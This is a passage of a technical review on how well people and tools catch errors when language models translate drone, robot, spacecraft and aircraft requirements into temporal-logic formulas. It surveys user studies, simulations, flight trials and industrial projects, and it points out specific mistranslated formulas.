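People also misread short formulas. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested students in a university logic course and 29 researchers with some experience of LTL. When they put short formulas into English, two groups of students made errors in 23% and 24% of their answers, and the researchers in 15%. They made more errors when writing formulas from English sentences: both groups of students got 47% wrong, and the researchers got 28% wrong. Danso and colleagues later took many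 of their benchmark sentences from this paper.

A typical mistake was to read an "always" into a formula that didn't have one. One formula about a panel of coloured lights was, in effect, `red -> X X X red`. Without a `G` ("always") at the front, it applies only if the red light is on at the start, but four of the researchers misread it as a rule for every moment.

Suppose an operator says, "If the battery is low, turn back at the next step," and the translator writes `battery_low -> X returning`. Like the faulty example in Bayat and colleagues' prompt, this formula restricts the drone only if its battery is low at take-off. A reviewer who mentally adds the missing "always" will think the formula covers the whole flight and approve it.

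The other common mistake was confusing strong "until" with weak "until". Suppose the operator says, "Wait at the depot until I call you," but may never call. The translator writes `waiting U called`, which uses strong until and so requires the call to come. The formula needed weak until, which also allows waiting forever. Half of one group of students and 9 of the 11 in another confused the two when reading formulas, as did two of the researchers. A reviewer who confused them would think the faulty formula was correct.

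In both examples, the reviewer's misreading cancels out the translator's mistake, so the formula seems to match the sentence. This matters in practice because translators, like reviewers, confuse "until" with related operators, as Quansah and Bonnah found.

### Reviewing with a language model's help

An operator could ask a language model to help with the review. Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, tested a related idea, but their participants inspected the text of requirements rather than formulas. They gave 34 engineering students the requirements for two simple video games, one to inspect with ChatGPT and the other without it. The students looked for problems such as vague pronouns, contradictions and inconsistent numbers. Half the students used ChatGPT in the first session, and the other half used it in the second, a week later.

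The students' average F1 score for detecting problems was about 8% lower with ChatGPT, and they didn't finish any faster. The 95% intervals around the two averages overlap, so the evidence for a real drop is not strong. Students who began with ChatGPT also improved less between sessions, by about 7% compared with 12% for those who began without it.

Broccia and colleagues suggest that some students relied on ChatGPT instead of reading the requirements closely, but they didn't measure this. The students used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A newer model would probably find more of the problems, so the score might rise even if students still relied on it too much.

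People's ratings of a machine-written specification are a poor test of whether they can review it. In *SpecSyn* (2026), participants rated machine-written specifications for computer programs about as highly as the reference versions, on a scale of 1 to 5. The machine-written specifications may have been good, but the ratings don't show that the same people would have noticed a bad one. In the capture-the-flag study, participants were nearly as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

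### Showing the operator a paraphrase

An English paraphrase spares the operator from reading symbols, but research from the 1990s found that people tend to interpret English specifications by everyday habit instead of strict logic. Hurley and colleagues therefore left English versions out of their experiment.

Another problem arises if the same model writes both the formula and the paraphrase. Suppose the operator types "If the battery gets low, come home," and the model writes `battery_low -> F home`, leaving out the "always". It then paraphrases the formula as "If the battery gets low, the drone will come home." This closely matches what the operator typed, so the operator approves the formula.

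This can happen in two ways. If the original sentence is still in the prompt, the model can repeat it without using the formula. If the sentence isn't there, the model may misread the formula the same way it miswrote it. A second model reduces this risk but doesn't remove it because, as Dai and colleagues point out, even different models tend to make correlated errors.

Ordinary software could write the paraphrase instead, using a fixed phrase for each operator. For the battery formula, it might print "Checked at take-off only: if the battery is low, the drone is home at some later moment." The software would work only from the formula, so it couldn't repeat the operator's sentence. If the formula contained 35, it would print "35 m", and an operator who had asked for 50 m would have a good chance of noticing. Long formulas would still be hard to follow, because nested rules remain nested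 in English. The indented text in the capture-the-flag study was close to this kind of paraphrase, and it didn't improve accuracy.

### Showing the operator a map

A map like the one ProMis draws covers every location at once, but small errors in distance are hard to see on it. On a screen 1,000 pixels wide that shows one kilometre, changing a 50 m rule to 35 m opens a ring only 15 pixels wide around each building. An operator who sees only the faulty map has nothing to compare it with. If the translator has produced both versions, the software could make the rings stand out by colouring the places where the two maps differ.

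The question shown with the map probably matters too. Asking "Is any place open that should be closed?" directs the operator's attention to errors that loosen a rule, whereas "Does this look right?" encourages the operator to check that the planned route is open, much as participants in the capture-the-flag study may have looked for a single winning plan.

A map can't easily show rules about order or time, such as "wait until I call you", and two formulas that differ only in a deadline may produce the same map.

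### Showing the operator a single flight

Software can also ask the operator to accept or reject concrete behaviours, as ARTEMIS does. Suppose the translator has produced two candidates, where $d$ is the distance to the nearest building:

$$A = G_{[0,1200]}(d \ge 50) \qquad\qquad B = G_{[0,1200]}(d \ge 35)$$

The software must find a flight that one candidate allows and the other forbids. Every flight that satisfies $A$ also satisfies $B$, so this flight must satisfy $B \wedge \neg A$, meaning that its closest approach to a building is at least 35 m but less than 50 m.

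| Closest approach | 50 m rule | 35 m rule | Does the answer separate the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | Forbids the flight | Forbids the flight | No |
| 40 m | Forbids the flight | Allows the flight | Yes |
| 60 m | Allows the flight | Allows the flight | No |

The program might ask, "The drone passes 40 m from the school and returns after 15 minutes. Is this acceptable?" The 35 m rule is wrong if the operator says no, and the 50 m rule is wrong if the operator says yes. The flight returns well within the 20-minute limit so that a "no" can't be an objection to lateness. The program also has to state the distance, because a route drawn 40 m from a school looks much like one drawn at 50 m.

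For a simple number, displaying the threshold and asking whether it is right may be quicker than using examples, since finding an unknown distance between 0 and 100 m to the nearest metre takes about seven yes-or-no questions. Examples are more useful for errors that operators can't see by reading a number, such as a misplaced bracket or a missing "always". For the battery rule, an example flight in which the battery runs low after ten minutes and the drone never returns would expose the error.

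### Choosing among candidates by judging examples

Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026) at Brown University tested this approach with people. Their paper, *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, presents PICK, a tool that finds examples on which several candidate translations disagree. PICK shows the examples in pairs, and the user accepts each one, rejects it or marks it "unsure".

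A candidate is eliminated after two answers contradict it. In early trials, one contradicting answer was enough, and many participants eliminated every candidate. A candidate also needs support from accepted examples, so it can't be selected merely because the others were eliminated. If no candidate remains, the user is told to recheck the wording, the candidates or their own answers. ARTEMIS doesn't give this warning.

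The experiments used online participants with programming experience. Participants in one experiment chose patterns that describe valid text, such as a time in 24-hour format, and those in another chose access policies, which state who may do what with which files or equipment. Control groups chose by reading the candidates, without judging examples. Each figure in the table is the share of 50 people who got the task right.

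| Task | Reading candidates only | Judging examples, candidates visible | Judging examples, candidates hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of a's and b's | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times of day | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Calendar dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Accounting policy | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Grading policy | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Network policy | 46% | 60% | 64% |

Judging examples led to higher scores on every task. For the strings, the dates and the accounting policy, the gain was statistically significant whether or not participants could see the candidates. In the dates task, every candidate was wrong. Most people who judged examples rejected them all, while most of those who only read the candidates chose one. Even among the 13 people in the control group who regularly used such patterns, none got both the strings and the dates right.

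Of these tasks, the access policies are the closest to rules about where a drone may fly. About a third of the people who judged examples still got the policies wrong, some by rejecting every candidate even though one was correct. For a safety rule, rejecting every candidate is better than approving a wrong one, because it stops the mission and prompts another attempt.

Prasad and colleagues also tested LTL, with 50 people who weren't expected to know the logic. The participants never saw a formula. Instead, they judged whether sequences of coloured lights met each of three requirements, such as "Red is on in exactly one state". Their judgments led to the correct formula 56% of the time. In two earlier studies, people trained in LTL had written correct formulas for the same requirements 43% and 44% of the time.

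This comparison favours PICK because its users always had a correct formula among the candidates, while the trained participants had to write their own. The wrong candidates came from those earlier participants rather than a language model. The result is still encouraging for operators because it suggests that people can help select a temporal formula without being able to read one. Those who reached the correct formula typically judged between 8 and 16 examples, which is reasonable for a rule that will apply to many flights but a lot for one that will be used only once.

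Other systems of this kind rely on simulated users. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, describe a program that can search millions of formulas. In one example, a delivery robot must follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. One candidate formula allowed the sequence pickup, pickup, delivery, so the program queried that sequence, and the answer "no" ruled the candidate out. It found the right formula after 16 such queries. When it compared every possible alternative, it identified all 36 test formulas, using fewer than seven queries on average beyond an initial ten.

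The simulated user always labelled examples correctly, but real people make mistakes. The program removes every formula that conflicts with an answer, so one mistake could eliminate the correct formula. PICK's rule of two contrary answers offers some protection but requires more questions.

### How many errors a reviewer would catch

Human review can help even if people aren't good at reading logic, because operators know what they intended and people can notice errors that machines miss. *AuXSpec* (2026) compares human review with machine proofs on 300 programming problems. Together, the two methods found errors in the specifications of 14 problems. Both methods flagged only 3 of the same problems, and each found errors that the other missed.

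A rough calculation shows the limits of relying on review alone. In the tests by Schön and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 translated 91% of the robot instructions correctly. Suppose an operator reviews 100 such formulas and judges each correctly 65% of the time, the average in the route-drawing experiment, whether the formula is right or wrong. The operator would accept about 3 of the 9 wrong formulas and reject about 32 of the 91 correct ones.

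| | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 91 correct formulas | 59 | 32 |
| 9 wrong formulas | 3 | 6 |

About 5% of the approved formulas would be wrong, compared with 9% of all formulas before the review. But the operator would also reject about five correct formulas for every wrong one they caught. An operator whose objections were usually mistaken might soon stop raising them. A reviewer with the bias towards "valid" found in the capture-the-flag study would reject fewer correct formulas but miss more errors.

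The calculation probably underestimates what a well-designed review could achieve, because the 65% comes from people judging long formulas in an unfamiliar game. An operator who sees the threshold as a plain number should catch a wrong distance far more often than that. Errors of grouping and time scope most need chosen examples or an independent check.

### From volunteers to professional operators

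The participants in these experiments were members of the public, students, online workers and researchers. Professional drone operators could do better or worse. They know their sites and vehicles, which should help them judge a map or a proposed flight, and they have more to lose from an accident than participants had from missing a small bonus payment. But they may also review constraints under time pressure, and may have grown complacent after weeks of correct translations. The capture-the-flag participants had not seen a long run of correct translations beforehand.

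The experiments also told participants exactly what counted as a win, whereas an operator may not have decided whether the 50 m rule applies during take-off. Siu and colleagues decline to apply their accuracy figures directly to people who check real robots, and the figures from the other studies call for the same caution. The tendency to approve is more likely to carry over than any particular percentage, because Siu and colleagues also found signs of it in the data from *Little Tricky Logic*, whose participants had training in LTL. Training in logic may therefore not be enough to protect professional operators from this tendency.

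A more informative experiment would have working operators review translations of their own requirements, some with planted errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) uses a suitable design, in which people supervising a coding agent receive code with no defect, a blatant defect, or a silent defect that passes the visible checks. In a drone version, the blatant defect could be a reversed comparison, and the silent one could be a value of 35 m instead of 50 m. Most of the translations would have to be correct, as in daily work, to test whether operators keep checking when errors are rare.

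## Simulations, flight trials and industrial projects

Testing a constraint in a whole system shows whether the mission succeeds, which benchmarks and review experiments can't show because they check only the constraint. Several groups have run such tests with constraints written by language models, mostly on a handful of missions. The results are encouraging but hard to interpret, because a mission can succeed even when its constraint is wrong.

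### A search flight with five no-fly zones

Ping and colleagues flew a DJI Matrice 300 RTK, a commercial drone with four rotors, over an outdoor site. The instruction was to search three rescue areas within 60 seconds while avoiding all no-fly zones. Their fine-tuned translator wrote

$$F_{[0,60]}S_1\wedge F_{[0,60]}S_2\wedge F_{[0,60]}S_3\wedge G_{[0,60]}\neg N_1\wedge\dots\wedge G_{[0,60]}\neg N_5$$

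where $S_1$ to $S_3$ mean that the drone is in a rescue area and $N_1$ to $N_5$ that it is in a no-fly zone. The translator and planner ran off the aircraft and sent their output to it over a wireless link. The drone visited all three areas in time, stayed out of the zones and detected a person waiting for rescue in the first area.

The paper describes only this mission. It doesn't report how many times the drone flew it, how close the drone came to the zones, or whether anyone checked the formula before take-off.

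The formula is looser than the instruction. It reduces "search" to "be in the area at some moment", so a drone could satisfy the formula by crossing one corner of each area. The no-fly rules also end at second 60, so they don't cover a later flight home. The translator had to copy only one number, 60, because the zone boundaries came from the map. The flight is therefore little evidence of whether the translator would copy "50 m" correctly.

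One of the group's simulations shows how success can hide an error. A drone had to avoid two obstacles and reach a goal, visiting one of two intermediate targets "along the way". With shortened names and without the time windows, the formula was:

```
(F target_1 | F target_2) & F goal & G !obstacle_1 & G !obstacle_2
```

Nothing here requires the drone to visit a target before the goal, so it could fly to the goal first and visit a target afterwards. In simulation it happened to visit a target first, so the mission looked correct.

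### When a wrong threshold affects the route

Suppose the operator wants 50 m from buildings and the translator writes 35 m. Let $c$ be the closest approach to a building on the planned route. The drone obeys the faulty constraint but breaks the operator's rule only if

$$35\le c<50$$

If the best route passes 70 m from the nearest building, the drone can fly it under either rule. If one mission in 20 has a route in the critical range, there is a 36% chance that 20 flights in a row would include no such route, and all 20 would look like evidence that the translation was right.

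The planner used by Ping and colleagues favours routes that satisfy every condition by a wide margin. This makes flights safer, but it can also make a wrong threshold even harder to notice by keeping the drone away from the distances at which the error would show.

Even a flight in the critical range reveals the error only if someone compares it with the operator's sentence instead of the formula.

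A better test would use a site where the two rules lead to different routes. If the goal lies behind two buildings that are 80 m apart, the drone can fly between them under the 35 m rule, staying 40 m from each, but must go around them under the 50 m rule. A developer could run this test in simulation, without risking a drone.

### Rejecting missions the vehicle cannot perform

In *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026) put a filter between the translator and the planner. The filter splits an STL formula into parts joined by "and". For each part, it computes the set of starting states from which the vehicle could satisfy that part, given its motion and the map. If the vehicle's starting state is outside even one of these sets, the filter rejects the mission. A language model then tells the operator which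 part is impossible and asks for a change.

The filter can miss conflicts between parts. As Choi and colleagues acknowledge, two parts may each be possible alone but impossible together.

In one simulation, a driverless school bus had to visit three pick-up points and return to its start between 8:30 and 9:00. A school zone that was closed until 9:00 made one point unreachable. ChatGPT-4o judged the mission possible, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 gave no firm answer. The filter correctly rejected the mission whichever of the three models translated it.

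But the filter tests whether a mission is possible and does not check that the formula matches the instruction. Compared with the prompt, the published formulas contain several errors unrelated to the school zone.

| Model | Instruction | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | Avoid three obstacles, which cover 22 grid squares | Keeps the bus out of only 9 of those squares |
| ChatGPT-4o | A construction zone closes tomorrow | Bans the zone today, for the first 26 time steps |
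| Llama 4 | Visit three pick-up points | Requires a fixed order |
| All three | Return to the start afterwards | Requires the bus to be at the start at some moment, which could be its departure |

If the bus had set off at 9:00, the mission might have passed the filter. A planner that relied on ChatGPT-4o's boundaries could then have routed the bus through part of an obstacle.

The group also flew a Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone, in a laboratory. One instruction was not to enter area t1 before reaching goal g1. To speed up planning, the software replaced this rule with two simpler ones, "never enter t1" and "eventually reach g1". Planning a 30-second mission then took 41 seconds instead of 286, and the flight succeeded. But the new rules are stricter than the instruction, so a mission that had to cross t1 after reaching g1 would have had no solution.

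To test the feedback, the researchers altered a formula so that the drone had to be in two distant areas at once. The filter identified the faulty part, and the language model suggested visiting the areas separately or dropping one. No operators took part, so the study doesn't show whether such messages help people correct their instructions. The paper reports no success rate over repeated flights.

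### Adding constraints to a spacecraft's trajectory program

In *Semantic Constraint Synthesis for Adaptive Trajectory Optimization via Large Language Models*, Brosius, Takubo and colleagues (2026) ran far more trials, all in simulation. A spacecraft had to move from 100 m behind another to 100 m ahead of it in about 7.6 hours. They gave GPT-5.2 a working trajectory-optimisation program and a new requirement, which it added to the program as Python code.

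The group tested three requirements:

- Stay within 30 m of the other spacecraft for at least 15,000 seconds in the middle of the trajectory.
- Be at a given position, 20 m from the other spacecraft, at a point in the middle.
- Use no more than 2 mm/s of total Delta-V (the sum of the speed changes made by the thrusters) in the first half, and stay behind the other spacecraft for the first 75% of the trajectory.

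Each requirement was tested 100 times in each of four set-ups. In two of them, GPT-4.1-mini wrote the constraint as a mathematical formula before GPT-5.2 wrote the code. A run succeeded if the code worked and the trajectory met the requirement within a margin.

| Set-up | Stay within 30 m | Given position | Delta-V and staying behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only, without a mathematical description of the problem | 5% | 0% | 0% |
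| Code only, with the description | 98% | 98% | 95% |
| Formula first, description withheld from the code-writing step | 91% | 51% | 90% |
| Formula first, description in both steps | 93% | 96% | 91% |

Almost every run failed without a description defining the program's variables and existing constraints. AeroGen's drone missions also depended on information about the system. Writing the formula first didn't help, though Brosius and colleagues expect it to be more useful for complex requirements.

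These scores measure the trajectory rather than the constraint, which matters because two constraints in the paper's example code don't match their requirements. The third requirement limits the total Delta-V to 2 mm/s, but the example limits each time step to 2 mm/s. The first half has about 100 steps, so the total could reach about 200 mm/s. The example for staying behind the other spacecraft refers to the middle time step on every pass through the loop, so it constrains only that moment. The paper doesn't explain how the tests measured total Delta-V, and these errors may be misprints that didn't affect the scores.

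### The effect of an expert's check

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) compared the same robot system with and without expert-checked formulas. GPT-4 chose the robot's actions one at a time, and a monitor blocked any action that would violate an LTL constraint. The researchers assumed that the person setting the constraints could verify each formula. In the experiments, LTL experts wrote the rules in English, GPT-4 translated them, and the experts checked the resulting formulas.

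The table shows how often a simulated household robot avoided breaking any rule. The first test had only rules about visiting rooms, and the second also had rules about handling objects.

| How the robot received the rules | Rooms | Rooms and objects |
|---|---|---|
| English rules in the prompt | 56% | 56% |
| Monitor with unchecked formulas | 84% | 94% |
| Monitor with expert-checked formulas | 100% | 100% |

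Mistranslated rules also led the robot to complete fewer tasks. It completed 76% of the tasks in the first test and 88% in the second with unchecked formulas, and 98% in both tests with formulas that experts had checked.

The group then ran two tasks, with up to ten rules, twice each on Spot, a four-legged robot. Spot broke no rules. But the researchers assumed that the expert-checked formulas contained no mistranslations, so this trial tested the monitor rather than the translator.

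Few operators could do the experts' job, since the rule "you can visit hallway at most three times" became a formula in which the hallway appears 13 times. Yang and colleagues left a dialogue-based version for untrained users to future work.

### Requirements for satellite software

Industrial projects usually translate requirements to verify software, not to plan a single mission. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements*, studied the software that turns a satellite towards the sun when its orientation is unknown or abnormal. Some of them also worked on the earlier study of 112 spacecraft requirements. Their system, AeroReq2LTL, rewrites each requirement in a fixed template, using a dictionary that links engineering phrases to software variables. Fixed rules then convert the rewritten requirement into LTL.

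The software's 38-page document contained 79 requirements. Experts translated 76 of them by hand to provide reference formulas and judged the other three too general to express in LTL.

| Method, all with GPT-4o | Correct formulas, out of 76 |
|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 27 |
| AeroReq2LTL without templates | 41 |
| AeroReq2LTL without the dictionary | 53 |
| Full AeroReq2LTL | 67 |

The full system also wrote formulas for the three requirements that shouldn't have had any, so it produced 79 formulas, of which 12 were unusable.

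Experts did much of their work before translation. The developers built the dictionary from eight earlier software packages, and aerospace engineers reviewed its entries, especially variables with similar names, such as `flagSP` and `flagSPS`. Experts also had to work out what some phrases meant in the software. For example, the condition that the satellite has rotated slower than 0.15 degrees per second for 44.8 seconds became a test of a counter called `dwCount`.

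This test is `dwCount > 44.8s` in the paper's text but `dwCount <= 44.8s` in a figure. The first fits the requirement better, because the condition should hold only after the counter reaches 44.8 seconds. The figure may contain a misprint, but a reversed comparison in the real dictionary would affect every formula that used the entry.

A verification tool then checked the satellite software against the 67 correct formulas and confirmed 63 of them. The researchers could identify the 67 correct formulas because they had the experts' reference formulas. An engineering team without references would have 79 formulas and not know which 12 were wrong. A complete system can have more than 1,000 requirements, and at the same error rate, over 100 of its formulas would be wrong.

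Ma and colleagues report that aerospace projects already use AeroReq2LTL, but they don't give error counts from that work.

### Requirements for landing gear

Meng, Lorch and colleagues, in *Transforming Natural Language Requirements to Formalism Using LLMs*, tested Mistral 7B at GE Aerospace, a maker of aircraft engines. Mistral 7B is a small, older model that can run on a company's own hardware. They used it to translate 19 published requirements for aircraft landing gear and scored nine translations as perfect, eight as nearly right and two as wrong.

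Every error the researchers found involved timing. LTL cannot express seconds directly, so they represented each second with a "next" operator. To detect a door that stays closed for more than seven seconds, the formula should check each of the next eight seconds. The model's formula checked seconds 1 to 6, skipped second 7 and checked second 8 twice. It could therefore report a fault even if the door had opened at second 7.

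Hall and Eiers avoided such formulas in their dialysis-machine study by describing only the machine's current state. But a description that leaves out time can't fully express a rule that a pump "stops and remains stopped". They warn against using their results in safety-critical applications without independent expert review.

At GE, someone who knew LTL rewrote the requirements before they went into the model, for instance replacing "the three doors" with the names of the front, left and right doors. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that other users would know less about which wordings the model can handle. The 19 scores therefore don't measure how the system would perform with an engineer's original sentences.

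One of the "perfect" formulas also looks doubtful. Under the requirement, the valves that extend and retract the gear may operate in normal mode only when all three doors are open. The formula keeps each valve off until normal mode is on *and* the doors are open. Read literally, it also keeps the valves off whenever normal mode is off, a case the requirement doesn't cover.

The GE system shows engineers two English versions of each formula, a fluent one written by the language model and a stilted one generated by fixed rules, with brackets to show the grouping. The study scored only the automatic steps, so it doesn't measure how many errors engineers would catch by reading the two versions.

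### Evidence from services and vehicles in use

None of these studies includes records from routine vehicle operations, such as the number of missions flown, the translations operators corrected, or incidents traced to a mistranslated constraint. The studies therefore can't show whether operators or regulators have recorded such incidents.

The clearest example of a deployed service is outside robotics. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service that turns written policies into logic and checks chatbots' answers against them. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes how the policy's author uploads a document, such as a set of rules on employee benefits, and language models extract variables and rules from it. The service links each rule to the passages that support it and scores how much of the document the rules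 cover. The author reviews the rules and tests them on example questions before using them. The service then reports problems in a chatbot's answers but doesn't block them.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises up to 99% accuracy in detecting correct chatbot answers, not in translating policies. The service can also approve a bad answer if the policy is missing a condition. In AWS's example, it might accept "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake.

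AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) introduces tools that help policy authors improve their policies with less manual work. However, these authors start from a written document and can test a policy that will apply to many conversations, unlike an operator who types one sentence for one flight.

The closest case from real vehicle operations is the Perseverance rover on Mars. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports drives of 210 m and 246 m in December 2025 along routes planned by Claude. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, Claude chose waypoints from overhead images and wrote the commands in the rover's own language. Claude wasn't translating an operator's rule into a constraint, so the drives are not evidence about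 that task.

Engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. They also changed part of the route because ground-level photographs, which Claude had not received, showed sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly. Few drone operators have a team to do this kind of checking for each flight.

Military projects may produce more direct evidence. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced up to $100 million in awards for software that lets US commanders direct fleets of vehicles in plain language, including "constraints, timing, and priorities". In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), unnamed sources said that OpenAI's technology would only translate spoken commands into instructions for the drones, and would not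 operate them or choose targets. The technology could still mistranslate a command. The OECD's *OpenAI Provides Voice Command AI for Pentagon Drone Swarm Competition* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, reported that the project had caused no harm as of February 2026.
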